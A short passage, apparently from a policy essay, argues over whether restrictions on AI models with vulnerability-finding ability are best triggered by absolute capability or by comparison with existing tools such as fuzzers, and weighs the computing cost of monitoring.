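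A threshold with no baseline cannot separate dangerous tools from useful ones. If "finds serious flaws in widely used software" triggered restrictions, fuzzers would have met that threshold years ago, and restricting them would have hurt the defenders who use them to repair programs. Safeguards also use resources. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring takes about 20% as much computing as the work it monitors. Restricting a model reduces harm only to the extent that attackers cannot get the same help elsewhere, which is what a baseline measures.

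The two positions conflict less if they are applied to different decisions. Absolute capability is a sensible trigger for steps that a company can reverse, such as tighter security or a delayed release, because a false alarm wastes only time and computing. A comparison with existing tools is more useful for deciding whether to keep a restriction for years, since there is then time to make the comparison. Even then, finding no uplift in a small trial would be weak grounds for removing the restriction, as the four successes against five in the laboratory trial illustrate.
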